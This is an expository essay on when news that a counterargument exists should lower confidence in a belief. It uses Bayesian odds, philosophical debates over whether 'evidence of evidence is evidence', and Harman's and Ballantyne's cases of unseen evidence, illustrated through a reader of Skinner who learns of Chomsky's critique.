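# When the mere existence of a counterargument should change belief

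## What you learn when you learn that a counterargument exists

A counterargument is an argument that some belief is false or poorly supported. People often learn that one exists well before they learn its reasoning. A textbook may mention that a theory has critics, or a friend may remember a devastating review but not its details. Philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief use the term "unpossessed evidence" for evidence or arguments that a person knows or suspects to exist but does not have. A similar problem comes up in AI safety, in an oversight method called debate. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. The judge may have to decide how much weight to give an objection without being able to check it.

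In an example from the philosophical literature, a well-read sixteen-year-old named Pat comes across *Science and Human Behavior* by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner was the best-known advocate of behaviourism, roughly the view that psychology should explain what people do by their history of rewards and punishments, not by inner mental processes. The book is the first work of psychology Pat has read to the end. She spends months looking for flaws, but Skinner answers each objection a few pages later or she can answer it herself, and she becomes a convinced behaviourist. Then she hears that a scientist named Noam Chomsky attacked Skinner's behaviourism and convinced some psychologists and linguists. She does not know what Chomsky wrote. She has learned nothing new about how people or animals behave, yet it would be odd for her to stay exactly as sure as she was.

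### Four different reports

Pat heard something more specific than "there is a counterargument". Four reports are easy to mistake for one another:

- Some argument against the belief exists.
- An argument exists that convinced competent people.
- Someone produced an argument when asked to.
- An argument exists and nobody has answered it.

Learning only that a counterargument exists is very weak evidence against a belief, because almost every belief has one. In 1865 Samuel Birley Rowbotham published a book of figures and charts in support of a flat earth, but learning that the book exists gives nobody a reason to doubt that the earth is round. An argument made to order is not much stronger evidence, at least when the person who made it could have argued the other side equally well. Pat's news is stronger evidence than either of these, because some psychologists and linguists took Chomsky's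 argument seriously when they could have dismissed it.

Pat has not heard whether anyone answered Chomsky. In a preface added in 1967 to *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky wrote that he knew of no attempt to meet his criticisms or to show that they were mistaken. This is the critic's own account, and a report that nobody tried to answer is weaker evidence for the critique than a report that people tried and failed. Behaviourists may have had no answer, or they may have thought the review beside the point. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that such silence should generally count against the silent side, because people who stop arguing have, on average, run out of arguments. It adds that both sides then have a reason to keep arguing interminably, and where they do, a reply is not much evidence of a strong position.

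Pat also cannot tell from the report how much of the belief the argument challenges. Chomsky was reviewing a book about language, which was not the book Pat read. According to *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* (2017), Chomsky objected, among other things, that parents were unlikely to shape children's speech as slowly and carefully as Skinner's account required, and that some regularities of grammar are not visible on the surface of sentences. A reader could accept both points and still think that behaviourism explains a good deal outside language, although Chomsky intended the review as a critique of behaviourist ideas about higher mental processes in general. Pat cannot draw any of these distinctions, and students who meet the dispute in a textbook may be only slightly better off, since textbooks on language development, as the 2017 article notes, often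 present it as if Chomsky won.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayesian epistemology gives a way to say how these reports differ. It treats belief as a matter of degree. A degree of belief, or credence, is a number between 0 and 1, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the standard rule for changing credences, conditionalization, as a short procedure. On learning E, a person drops the credence of every possibility incompatible with E to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. For a hypothesis H this amounts to Bayes' rule:

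P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

The same rule holds for the negation of H. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(E) and leaves the odds form:

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose Pat is 80 per cent confident in behaviourism, which is odds of 4 to 1. She thinks there would be a 30 per cent chance of a critique that convinces competent psychologists if behaviourism were true, since good scientists sometimes make the same mistake, and a 90 per cent chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.9, or one third. When she learns that such a critique exists, her odds fall to 4 to 3, and her confidence to about 57 per cent.

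These figures are invented, but they show that Pat needs to estimate how often true theories and false theories attract critiques of this sort. She can do that without a view about what Chomsky wrote. If she learns only that someone has written against Skinner, both probabilities are close to 1, because a famous and ambitious book will attract opponents whether or not it is right. The ratio between them is then also close to 1, so the odds barely change.

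### What follows when no counterargument turns up

If hearing of a good counterargument would lower Pat's confidence, then failing to hear of one must raise it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), derives this from the probability axioms. A person's present credence must equal the average of the credences that person might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

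P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

Suppose Pat has heard nothing yet and is about to ask a well-informed teacher whether any critique of Skinner has convinced competent psychologists. On the figures above, she should expect a yes with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. A yes would lower her confidence to 57 per cent. A no would multiply her odds by 0.7/0.1, to 28 to 1, and raise her confidence to about 97 per cent. The average of the two, weighted by the probability of each answer, is her initial 80 per cent.

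Yudkowsky illustrates the opposite habit with Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and described in 1631 how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches pretend to be virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as further proof. Someone reasons the same way if they take attacks on a theory as a sign that its critics feel threatened by it, and the absence of attacks as a sign that it is irrefutable.

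Abram Demski, in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), points out that the principle allows people to predict the direction in which a belief will move. Pat should think it more likely than not, by 58 to 42, that her teacher's answer will make her more confident. The rise is more likely than the fall but smaller, so the expected change is zero. More important here, Demski also points out that the balance is between making an observation and not making it, so how much Pat should learn from silence depends on whether she would have heard anything. Suppose she asks nobody, as in her months alone with Skinner's book, and has a one in ten chance of coming across the critique if it exists. Then the probability that she hears of it is 0.03 if behaviourism is true and 0.09 if it is false. The ratio is still one third, so hearing of it still lowers her confidence to 57 per cent.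 But the probabilities of hearing nothing are now 0.97 and 0.91, so silence raises her confidence only from 80 to 81 per cent.

Stuart Armstrong, in *The failure of counter-arguments argument* (2013), extends the principle from counterarguments that never appear to counterarguments that appear and fail. A reader who cannot find a flaw in an argument has learned mostly about their own ability to find flaws. The argument gets much stronger support when well-informed opponents look for flaws and offer only poor objections. This has to be so, because good objections would have been evidence against it. Armstrong applied this to the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, attributing 30 per cent of its strength to the argument itself and 70 per cent to the failure of its critics.

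That split is one person's estimate, and it rests on Armstrong's own judgment that the critics had failed. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a creationist also finds that every objection fails. The test is therefore least reliable for people who already hold the belief strongly, and Armstrong agreed that this was a problem. Another commenter observed that whoever controls a discussion can let in only the bad criticisms. Armstrong replied that effective criticisms could reasonably be expected to reach print, which is plausible for an open academic dispute but much less so elsewhere.

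### Why an argument with no new facts can be news

If Chomsky's critique reported observations that were new to Pat, it is easy to see why it bears on her belief. But suppose it contained no new facts, only reasoning from things she already accepted. The standard Bayesian theory has trouble with this case because it requires logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth, and so of everything that follows from what one knows.

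The requirement comes from an argument about betting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation should be willing to pay $75 and $30 for two bets, exactly one of which will pay $100, and so loses $5 whatever happens. The theory counts credences that permit a sure loss as irrational. A logical truth holds in every possible state of the world, so a bet against it always loses, and anything short of certainty looks irrational too. A reasoner who met this standard would have seen on first reading whether Skinner's conclusions followed and whether they clashed with anything already known. Such a reasoner would learn only about psychologists, and nothing about Skinner's conclusions, from a report that somebody had found a counterargument based on known facts.

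Nobody meets the Bayesian standard of being certain of every logical truth. Wolfgang Schwarz notes in *Logical omniscience* (2026) that people say they do not know the twelfth digit of pi, complain of wrong change when they have miscounted, and make stupid moves at chess. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber argued that not knowing the smallest prime above one million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. He also argued that the standard gets science wrong. In 1915, Einstein showed that his new equations accounted for a shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century but could not explain. Because the shift was already certain, its probability was 1, and conditionalizing on it would leave the theory's probability unchanged. Yet Einstein did become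 more confident. Garber's explanation is that Einstein learned a logical relation: the equations entail the shift.

One way to loosen the theory so that people can learn logic is the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1967 proposal that a possibility should stay open for a person until their own experience or reasoning has ruled it out, even if a better logician could have ruled it out long ago. Pat can then be unsure about R, the claim that a sound refutation of behaviourism can be built from facts she already has. Behaviourism and R cannot both be true, so her credences in them cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. While she is 80 per cent confident in behaviourism, she can be at most 20 per cent confident in R. If the news about Chomsky raises her confidence in R to 40 per cent, her confidence in behaviourism must fall to 60 per cent or less, even though she cannot name one step of the refutation.

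Colin Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that Garber's approach and its successors have serious internal difficulties and cannot solve the problem about Mercury, which he thinks has a classical Bayesian solution. This dispute is about how to model old evidence. Whichever side is right, Pat still doesn't know everything that follows from her own beliefs.

*Fact-Free Learning* (Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) is about how easily intelligent people can overlook patterns in what they already know. In its example, Ann believes that Russia might well start a war against a Western country. Bob asks her to name wars between two democracies. She offers Britain and the United States in 1812, cannot get much further once Bob excludes colonial wars, and concludes that Russia may be less dangerous than she thought. Bob gave her no new facts. Ann had sorted the wars she knew by date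 and region but never by type of government, so she hadn't noticed how few were between democracies.

Aragones and colleagues then show that such patterns can be hard to find even in tidy data. Picking the best 13 explanatory variables out of 100 by trying every combination takes about 7 × 10^15 regressions, or more than twenty-two years at ten million a second. There is probably no shortcut, because they prove that deciding whether a given number of variables can reach a given level of accuracy is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed answer to such a problem quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Many arguments are also easier to check than to find. Pat might follow Chomsky's reasoning in an afternoon and still never have come up with it in her months with Skinner, so hearing that somebody else did tells her something she could not easily have worked out herself.

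### Defeaters and higher-order evidence

Philosophers often discuss cases like Pat's without numbers, in terms of defeaters. A defeater is something that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence for it is poorer than it seemed. For example, a visitor to a gallery sees a table that looks pink, then learns that some of the tables there are white ones under pink lamps. The table may still be pink, but its looking pink is no longer enough to show that it is. It is a further question whether merely knowing that one lacks much of the evidence can be a defeater, as Nathan Ballantyne has argued.

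Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well someone has reasoned. Suppose a pilot calculates that the fuel will last, then learns that the cabin is low on oxygen, which impairs judgement without the pilot noticing. The oxygen reading isn't evidence about how much fuel is in the tank, but it is a good reason to distrust the calculation. Pat's news is partly higher-order evidence, because she had relied on her own failure to find a flaw in Skinner and now knows that people with far more training believe they have found one.

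## Estimating how much the news should move you

Pat estimates how likely her news was if behaviourism was true and how likely it was if behaviourism was false. Each estimate combines the chance that somebody produces the argument with the chance that word of it then reaches her. Either chance may differ between sound critiques and poor ones.

### Three worked cases

These illustrations use invented probabilities. In each, someone starts out 90 per cent confident in a belief, or odds of 9 to 1.

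| What the person learns | Probability if the belief is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is an objection to their view on a contested question | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 89.9% |
| There is an objection to a technical claim that specialists rarely dispute | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1/6 | 60% |
| A search that might have found a strong objection found only a weak one | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | about 96% |

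One contested question is whether people have free will. Philosophers have published objections to every answer, so the existence of another was nearly certain in advance. Learning of it lowers the odds that your answer is right only from 9:1 to 8.91:1.

The technical claim might be that a certain bridge design is safe in high winds. Engineers seldom dispute such claims when they are true, so suppose a true claim has a one in five chance of drawing an objection from a specialist, and the objection then has a one in two chance of reaching an outsider. The product is the 0.1 in the table. If the claim is false, an objection is more likely to arise (three in four) and more likely to spread (four in five), which gives 0.6. An outsider is therefore six times as likely to hear an objection if the claim is false, so hearing one lowers the odds that it is true from 9 to 1.5.

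The result is sensitive to rough guesses. If the 0.6 could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9, the new confidence ranges from 75 down to 50 per cent. The result also depends on the starting confidence. Someone who began at 99 per cent would fall only to 94.

In the third case, the person learns of an objection and becomes more confident. A strong objection would probably have turned up if the belief were false, so finding only a weak one supports the belief. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, analyse the reverse case, in which weak praise lowers the reader's opinion of someone. A reader who expected to hear about James's abilities but hears only about his manners infers that there was nothing better to report. Both inferences depend on having good reason to expect something stronger, so a weak objection found after a careless search would hardly change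 the odds.

The first case also illustrates a general limit. Because no probability can exceed 1, the likelihood ratio can never be lower than the probability of the news if the belief is true. Someone who thought there was a 95 per cent chance of meeting such an objection even if they were right can lose at most a twentieth of their odds. From 90 per cent, that takes them no lower than 89.5. An objection they would have predicted anyway should barely change their belief. But the prediction has to match the news, and expecting somebody to object differs from expecting an objection that persuades half the specialists in a field.

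### "Evidence of evidence is evidence"

In 2007 the philosopher Richard Feldman proposed that "evidence of evidence is evidence", meaning that evidence that there is evidence for a claim is itself evidence for that claim. Tal and Comesaña, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?* (2017), quote his example of theists and atheists who each have a private insight they cannot pass on. Each side knows that the other's insight counts for something, and Feldman saw no reason for people to favour an insight merely because it is their own. If the principle held without exception, news of evidence against a belief would always be a reason to be less sure of it, so we would know at least the direction of the change without making any estimates.

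*Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence* (Fitelson 2011) gives a counterexample with playing cards. Someone draws a card at random from a standard deck, and John knows which card it is. An onlooker learns only that the card is black. This doubles the probability that John knows the card is the ace of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26, and if he does know that, he has conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. So the onlooker has evidence that John has evidence for an ace. But the probability of an ace is still 1/13, since it was 4/52 before the news and is 2/26 after it.

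The news made each black ace twice as likely and ruled out both red ones. The same can happen with counterarguments. If Pat learns that Skinner's critic is a linguist, she should think it more likely that the critic has a good objection about language and less likely that the critic has one about experiments on rats. Her confidence in behaviourism as a whole may not change.

A defender of the principle might reply that the news and John's evidence together do support an ace. Fitelson answers with another case. An onlooker learns that Joe has a full head of white hair. This makes it more likely that John, who knows Joe's age, knows that Joe is over 35, and men over 35 are more likely to be bald. But Joe is certainly not bald, because he has a full head of hair.

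In his final version, Feldman holds only that if one person has evidence that another has evidence for a claim, then the first person has some evidence for it too. Comesaña and Tal, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)* (2015), show that this is true but trivial. Suppose someone learns that a card is black. It follows that the card is not the jack of hearts, and that fact, taken alone, makes an ace slightly more likely. Some such fact is always available, because whatever a person learns (call it E) entails "E or the card is an ace", which supports an ace.

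### Roche's repair

Fitelson's card case concerns one particular piece of evidence, the ace of spades. When we hear that a counterargument exists, we usually don't know what it is. Roche adapted the case to cover this in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* (2014). Suppose John sees the card only if it is the ace of spades, and otherwise learns nothing about it. The news that the card is black then doubles the probability that John has any evidence for an ace, but the probability of an ace is still 1/13.

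Roche's repair uses screening off. One fact screens off another when, once you know the first, the second adds nothing on the question at hand. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) gives the example of a detective who looks for a suspect's fingerprints because they would show that the suspect was at the scene. If the detective already knows that the suspect was there when the crime happened, the prints add nothing to the case.

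Roche needs only a weaker condition. Let E be the news, H the claim in question, and S the claim that somebody has strong evidence for H. The condition has two parts:

P(H|S and E) ≥ P(H|S)

P(H|not-S and E) ≥ P(H|not-S)

In other words, for someone who already knows whether the strong evidence exists, the news must not count against H. If E makes S more likely, S makes H more likely, and both parts of the condition hold, then E makes H more likely. To see why, write the probability of H after the news as an average over the two possibilities:

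P(H|E) = P(S|E) × P(H|S and E) + P(not-S|E) × P(H|not-S and E)

By Roche's condition, P(H|E) is at least P(S|E) × P(H|S) + P(not-S|E) × P(H|not-S). The original probability of H is the same weighted average, but with P(S) and P(not-S) as the weights. The news makes S more likely, and H is more likely if S is true, so the average rises and P(H|E) is greater than P(H).

The altered card case does not meet the second part of the condition. If John has no evidence for an ace, the card is not the ace of spades, and the probability of an ace is 3/51. If the card is also black, the only possible ace is the ace of clubs, and the probability drops to 1/25.

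Roche also gives an everyday case where the condition holds. The head of a department has emailed everyone that a meeting is at 4:30 tomorrow, but a trusted colleague is confident that it is at 3:30 today. The colleague's confidence suggests that they have good evidence, perhaps word of a change or of a typing error in the email. If they have strong evidence, their confidence adds nothing. If they don't, their confidence still counts slightly in favour of 3:30 today, because people who are confident without strong evidence usually have evidence that is nearly as strong. So learning that the colleague is confident should make 3:30 today more likely.

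### The no-defeater version and its critics

Tal and Comesaña accept that Roche's condition is sufficient, but they object that it is too strict. The news that a card is either the ace of spades or the jack of clubs raises the probability of an ace to one half, although it fails the second part of the condition. They also think the principles should be about whether there is evidence, regardless of whether John or anyone else has it. If all the researchers on a question announced that they had found excellent evidence, then died before describing it, nobody would have the evidence any longer, but the announcement would still matter.

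They propose instead that news of evidence for a claim supports the claim, unless the news also defeats that support. They add the exception because of reports such as "there is evidence that it rained here a million years ago, but it did not rain". The first half would normally support the claim that it rained, but the second half cancels that support.

Moretti, in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence* (2016), tried to refute the new version with two unrelated claims, that Aristotle snored and that there is a mouse in Moretti's house. Aristotle's snoring makes it more likely that both claims are true, and if both are true, there is a mouse. So the snoring seems to be evidence that there is evidence of a mouse, though it has no bearing on whether there is one.

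McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña* (2019), replies that Moretti has changed the subject from whether there is any evidence of a mouse to one particular piece of it. Suppose the probability that Aristotle snored is 2/3, the probability of a mouse is 1/2, and we consider only facts about these two matters. A true fact that strongly supports a mouse then exists exactly when there is a mouse, and snoring doesn't make that more likely. A fact that gives moderate support exists when there is a mouse or Aristotle did not snore, and snoring makes that less likely. A fact that gives very weak support always exists. Moretti's example therefore doesn't work at any level of support.

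Roche's reply, also called *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, returns to the meeting example with stranger numbers. The onlooker is 85 per cent sure that the meeting is at 3:30 today, then learns that John is confident of it. This raises the probability that John has strong evidence from 2/3 to 9/10. If John has strong evidence, the probability that the meeting is at 3:30 is 0.9. But Roche stipulates that whenever John is confident without strong evidence, he is wrong. The new probability is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0, or 81 per cent, down from 85.

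Roche's argument refutes a no-defeater principle about the evidence John has. Roche also meant it to refute Tal and Comesaña's principle, which is about the evidence that exists, but McCutcheon argues that it fails to do so. If the meeting is at 3:30, that fact is true evidence for the claim, whether or not John has it. Evidence can therefore exist without John having it, but Roche's argument works only if the evidence that exists is the same as the evidence he has.

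McCutcheon has a counterexample that does work. A machine draws one of five balls, v, w, x, y and z, with probabilities 1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 2/8 and 3/8. The claim is that the ball is v or w, which has probability 1/4. A true fact that makes this claim at least 2/3 likely exists exactly when the ball is v, w or x, so the probability that there is such evidence is 3/8. News that the ball is w, x or y raises that probability to 1/2. The news doesn't defeat the support, since the news and the existence of the evidence together leave only w and x, which makes the claim 1/2 likely. But the news alone leaves the probability of the claim at 1/4. Roche's condition correctly excludes this case, because the claim has probability 2/3 given that the evidence exists, and adding the news lowers it to 1/2.

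### Which version covers a counterargument

News that a counterargument exists most resembles Tal and Comesaña's version, because it concerns an unspecified argument that no particular person needs to have. But Tal and Comesaña also show that the existence of some true supporting fact is little reason to believe a claim. Suppose the card is the seven of hearts. Then it is true that the card is "an ace or the seven of hearts", and that fact alone makes an ace 80 per cent likely. There is a fact like this whichever card it is. So an onlooker who has seen nothing already knows that some true evidence makes an ace at least 80 per cent likely, but should still put the probability of an ace at 1/13, because the evidence is misleading for 48 of the 52 cards. Similarly, a critic can find true facts that seem to count against almost any true belief.

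The no-defeater version also doesn't help someone who is certain that the counterargument exists. As Roche points out, when the news entails that there is evidence, adding "there is evidence" to it changes nothing. Checking for a defeater is then the same as checking whether the news supports the conclusion, which was the original question. Roche's own principle is no better. If the news is simply that the evidence exists, E and S are the same claim, and requiring S to make H more likely assumes the answer. Someone who knows only that a counterargument exists has to go back to the likelihood ratio.

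Roche's principle covers the fuller report Pat received, that competent people rejected behaviourism after reading the critique. Here H is the claim that behaviourism is false, and S is the claim that these people have strong evidence for H. Both parts of the condition are plausible for the same reasons as with the trusted colleague. Pat can use them to work out which way to move her belief, but not how far.

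How far Pat should move depends partly on what the critics know that Pat does not. In *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence*, Eder and Brössel consider two people who reason in the same way and whose evidence is all true. They argue that if the other person has all of one's own evidence and more, one should adopt that person's credence. If each has evidence that the other lacks, the result depends on how the two bodies of evidence fit together. Eder and Brössel measure support by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the total support is the sum of three terms: the support from one's own evidence, the support from the other person's, and a term that is positive if the two fit together better when the claim is true than when it is false.

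The last term can cancel the second, as in their story of a detective named Melina. Melina has good evidence that Lefty committed a crime, and she knows that the chief of police is having a secret affair with Lefty. A colleague then tells her that he and the chief have found evidence against another suspect, Righty. Melina need not become less sure, because if Lefty is guilty, the affair would lead her to expect misleading evidence against someone else. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it was for the contested question. Melina's prior knowledge of the affair matters because almost anyone can invent a reason to dismiss unwelcome evidence after hearing it.

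### After reading the argument

Yudkowsky argued in a December 2007 essay that once Pat has read Chomsky's review, she should care very little how many psychologists it convinced. A later thread, *Seq Rerun Argument Screens Off Authority*, discussed the essay. Suppose a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener has good reason to believe the geologist and doubt the teenager. But if both then present full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out, the geologist keeps at most a minor advantage.

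Yudkowsky's explanation is a causal chain. True claims tend to have good arguments for them, and experts come to believe the claims because of the arguments. Someone who knows only what the experts believe has to work back from the belief to the likely existence of good arguments, and from there to the truth of the claim. Someone who has the argument can start from it directly:

P(claim|argument and expert belief) = P(claim|argument)

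Pat's confidence fell from 80 to 57 per cent when she heard of the critique. If she can judge it perfectly, she should go back to 80 per cent and adjust for the argument itself. The 57 per cent already includes a guess at how good the argument would be, so adjusting from there would count the critique twice.

Yudkowsky did not think the weight of authority ever drops to zero. Experts are more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and some steps in an argument rest on intuitions that take decades to acquire. An early commenter added that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. Above all, the equation assumes that the reader can tell a good argument from a bad one. A reader who can't knows only their own verdict on the argument, which doesn't screen off what specialists think.

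How much reading an objection should change a belief depends on how well the reader can judge it. In another invented example, one reader's confidence has fallen to 60 per cent after hearing of a specialist's objection, while another's is still 89.9 per cent after hearing of an objection on a contested question. Each then reads the objection and thinks they have found a fatal flaw in it. If they are careful readers, who would find such a flaw in 95 per cent of objections to true beliefs and 5 per cent of objections to false ones, their confidence rises to 97 and 99 per cent, and the source of the objection hardly matters any more. If they are poor readers, for whom the two rates are 60 and 50 per cent, their confidence rises only to 64 and 91 per cent, and most of the original difference remains.

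Philosophers disagree about whether doubts about one's own reasoning can weaken even a good argument. Weatherson discusses someone who makes a simple, valid deduction, then learns that they have taken a drug that impairs deduction in most people. David Christensen holds that this is evidence against the conclusion. Weatherson thinks that Christensen's view requires a person's judgement to screen off the evidence behind it. He rejects that principle because the premises still entail the conclusion and the person still has them. This defends only readers who followed the argument correctly, not those who mistakenly think they did.

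## When knowing that you lack evidence is a reason to doubt

Pat had heard about Chomsky, but people also lack a great deal of evidence that nobody has mentioned to them. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether that can matter too. Much of the discussion goes back to three stories in which someone believes the truth for good reasons but is unaware of misleading evidence nearby.

### Harman's three cases

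The stories come from Harman's *Thought, Selections* (1973). A library detective recognizes Tom and sees him hide a book under his coat and leave with it. The detective testifies to this before a university council and goes back to work. Later that day, Tom's mother tells the council that Tom was thousands of miles away and that he has an identical twin, Buck. She is lying, but nobody else at the hearing knows that, and the detective doesn't know she exists.

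Donald tells a friend that he will spend the summer in Italy, and the friend sees him off at the airport. Donald is in Italy, but he has arranged for the friend to receive letters, sent from San Francisco, saying that he is in San Francisco. Two of these letters are unopened in the friend's mail.

Jill reads a true newspaper report that an assassin has killed a political leader. But the leader's associates, fearing a coup, have since announced on national television that the bullet killed a secret service man instead. Everyone except Jill has heard the announcement.

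Harman thinks that the detective, the friend and Jill do not have knowledge, because there is evidence they have not seen. He thinks they would have it if the stories were slightly different. The detective would know if the council knew that the mother was a pathological liar, the friend would know if Donald never posted the letters, and Jill would know if a saboteur cut the transmitter wire before the broadcast. Yet the testimony, the letters and the announcement still exist in these versions, and hearing of them would still be a reason to doubt. Harman admitted that he had no criterion for separating the two sets of cases.

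Harman points out that there is always some fact that would take away a person's justification for a belief if they learned it, so people would know nothing if knowledge required that there be no such fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detective is 99 per cent sure that Tom took the book, and that ticket 5,417 is going to win a lottery with a million tickets. Then it is true that either ticket 5,417 will win or Tom did not take the book. If the detective learned only that, the probability that Tom took the book would fall to about 0.01 per cent, because a mistake about Tom is ten thousand times as likely as a win for one particular ticket.

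### Knowledge or justification?

Harman classed the three stories as Gettier cases, in which someone has a true and justified belief that is not knowledge. Mary, for example, has excellent evidence that her friend Nogot owns a Ford, and concludes that one of her friends owns a Ford. Nogot no longer owns one, but another friend does. Mary's conclusion is true, but she reached it through the false belief that Nogot owns a Ford. Harman thinks the detective's reasoning also includes a false step, because anyone who draws a conclusion from evidence also concludes, usually without noticing, that they haven't missed any undermining evidence.

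On Harman's view, then, unseen evidence can destroy knowledge but leaves justification intact. Other philosophers have since used the same stories to argue that it can destroy justification too. Goldberg (2024), in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, points out that Harman would have rejected this use of the stories, but argues that Harman's position is not viable. That leaves two options. One is to say that the unseen evidence has no bearing on knowledge in these cases, and then explain why so many people feel that Jill does not know. The other is to say that it destroys her knowledge by defeating her justification, which means accepting the minority view that what other people may expect of us affects whether our beliefs are justified.

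In *On Social Defeat*, Madison thinks that Jill probably does know. She was lucky to see the newspaper and miss the broadcast, but given the report she read, it is no accident that she is right. Readers who still feel that she doesn't know can say that her belief could too easily have been false, since someone who relies on reputable news might well have turned on the television. Neither explanation depends on what anyone expects of Jill.

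The case for expectations is that they explain some otherwise puzzling differences between cases. Harman later suggested that evidence a person lacks can undermine their knowledge if they could obtain it. As Madison recounts, John Pollock replied that a fake letter hidden under the friend's doormat would be just as easy to obtain as one in the mail, but would not affect what the friend knows. Pollock explained this by saying that society expects people to read their mail but doesn't expect them to look under their doormats.

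### Evidence you should have had

*Should have known* (Goldberg 2017) had already defended a view of this kind. It holds that people should have known something if others have legitimate expectations of them that they could meet only by knowing it, even if their evidence left them in no position to know. For example, a daycare worker who has lost a child on an outing should know where the child is, even with no means of finding out. In another standard example, from Hilary Kornblith, a young physicist named Jones presents a paper, wanting only praise, and doesn't listen when a senior colleague raises a devastating objection.

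In *On the Epistemic Significance of Evidence You Should Have Had* (2016), Goldberg turned the idea into an upper limit on justification. A belief can be no more justified than it is on the evidence the person has, and no more justified than it would be if they added the evidence they should have had. Missing evidence can therefore lower this limit but never raise it. Goldberg accepts that missing evidence lowers the limit even for people who have good but misleading reasons to expect that evidence to support their belief.

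Benton (2016), in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, objects that Goldberg's principle gives odd results if justification is probabilistic. Suppose Jones's evidence makes his theory 90 per cent likely, and hearing the objection would lower that to 40. On Goldberg's principle, the theory's justification is already at 40 per cent while Jones is ignoring his colleague, so it would not fall when he finally listened. Benton thinks it should fall at that point. If Jones cannot tell whether the comment he missed was friendly or hostile, his evidence supports 90 per cent.

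Benton also doubts that expectations can create the required obligation. If a professor has always returned referee reports within a week, editors will reasonably expect the next one within a week, but the professor breaks no rule by taking longer. Madison gives a similar example about knowledge. If a reliable source tells you that a stranger grew up in town, you are entitled to expect the stranger to know the best restaurants. But if the source was mistaken and the stranger has just arrived, your expectation hardly means that the stranger ought to know them.

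In Benton's last example, you are at the pub with Blake when you get a text that you know is about where he is. You don't read it, but it says, wrongly, that he is at the park. Perhaps you ought to read it, but leaving it unread does not make you any less justified in thinking that Blake is at the pub. If you had only a note from Blake saying that he was heading there, the unread text might matter. Benton concludes that whether missing evidence defeats a belief can depend on whether the person already knows, in which case defeat cannot explain who knows and who does not. A simpler explanation may be that one mistaken text can greatly lower your confidence when the odds that Blake is at the pub are four to one, as they might be with only the note, but hardly changes it when they are a million to one, as they might be when you are with him.

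Jones should be less confident if he saw that a senior colleague was objecting, whatever anyone expected of him, because he then has the same kind of information as Pat. If he noticed nothing, he may be a bad scientist, but he has no reason to change his mind. Harman's detective has no reason to either, since he cannot respond to testimony from a woman he has never heard of.

### Ballantyne's unread books

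Nathan Ballantyne's examples are about people who know they are missing some of the evidence. Years ago, Sammy studied a dozen articles and a couple of books about free will and became a compatibilist, someone who thinks free will is possible even if everything was determined in advance. At the library, she notices several dozen books on free will that she has never opened, some of which argue against her view. Holden formed careful opinions about government spending fifteen years ago. He now searches Google and JSTOR, a database of academic journals, and gets thousands of results, including recent work that clearly challenges his position.

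Their old reasons still seem right to both of them, but Ballantyne offers three arguments that they have acquired a defeater. Each starts from a general principle that people in a certain situation have a prima facie defeater, which takes away their justification unless something else cancels it. The remaining premises are that the person is in that situation and that nothing cancels the defeater.

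The meta-defeater argument has the most sweeping principle. Under this principle, evidence that a belief has a defeater relative to some body of evidence is itself a prima facie defeater for that belief relative to any body of evidence. Sammy's shelf seems to be such evidence, since a person who had read only the books against compatibilism would have good reason to reject compatibilism.

A critic of all three arguments replies that this principle gives far too much weight to very weak evidence. Nobody would accept that compatibilism has been proved false just because some selection of evidence counts against it. The critic also finds the principle incoherent. If the defeater works against any body of evidence, it also works against evidence that includes whatever was supposed to cancel it, so nothing could ever cancel it. Ballantyne might avoid the incoherence by replacing "any" with "most",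 but the evidence would be no stronger.

The overlooked-defeater argument starts from a more plausible principle: if you have reason to think you have very likely missed defeaters for a belief, you have a prima facie defeater for it. Its weak point is the claim that Sammy and Holden have such a reason merely because they have read so little. Isa, a historian of philosophy, knows that heavy smoking is linked to lung disease. She has read almost none of the medical research, but that gives her no reason to think the research contains a defeater. Everybody has only a small part of the evidence on almost everything, including people whose beliefs would survive the rest. The critic compares inferring missed defeaters from this fact to predicting heart disease from the fact that someone has a digestive system.

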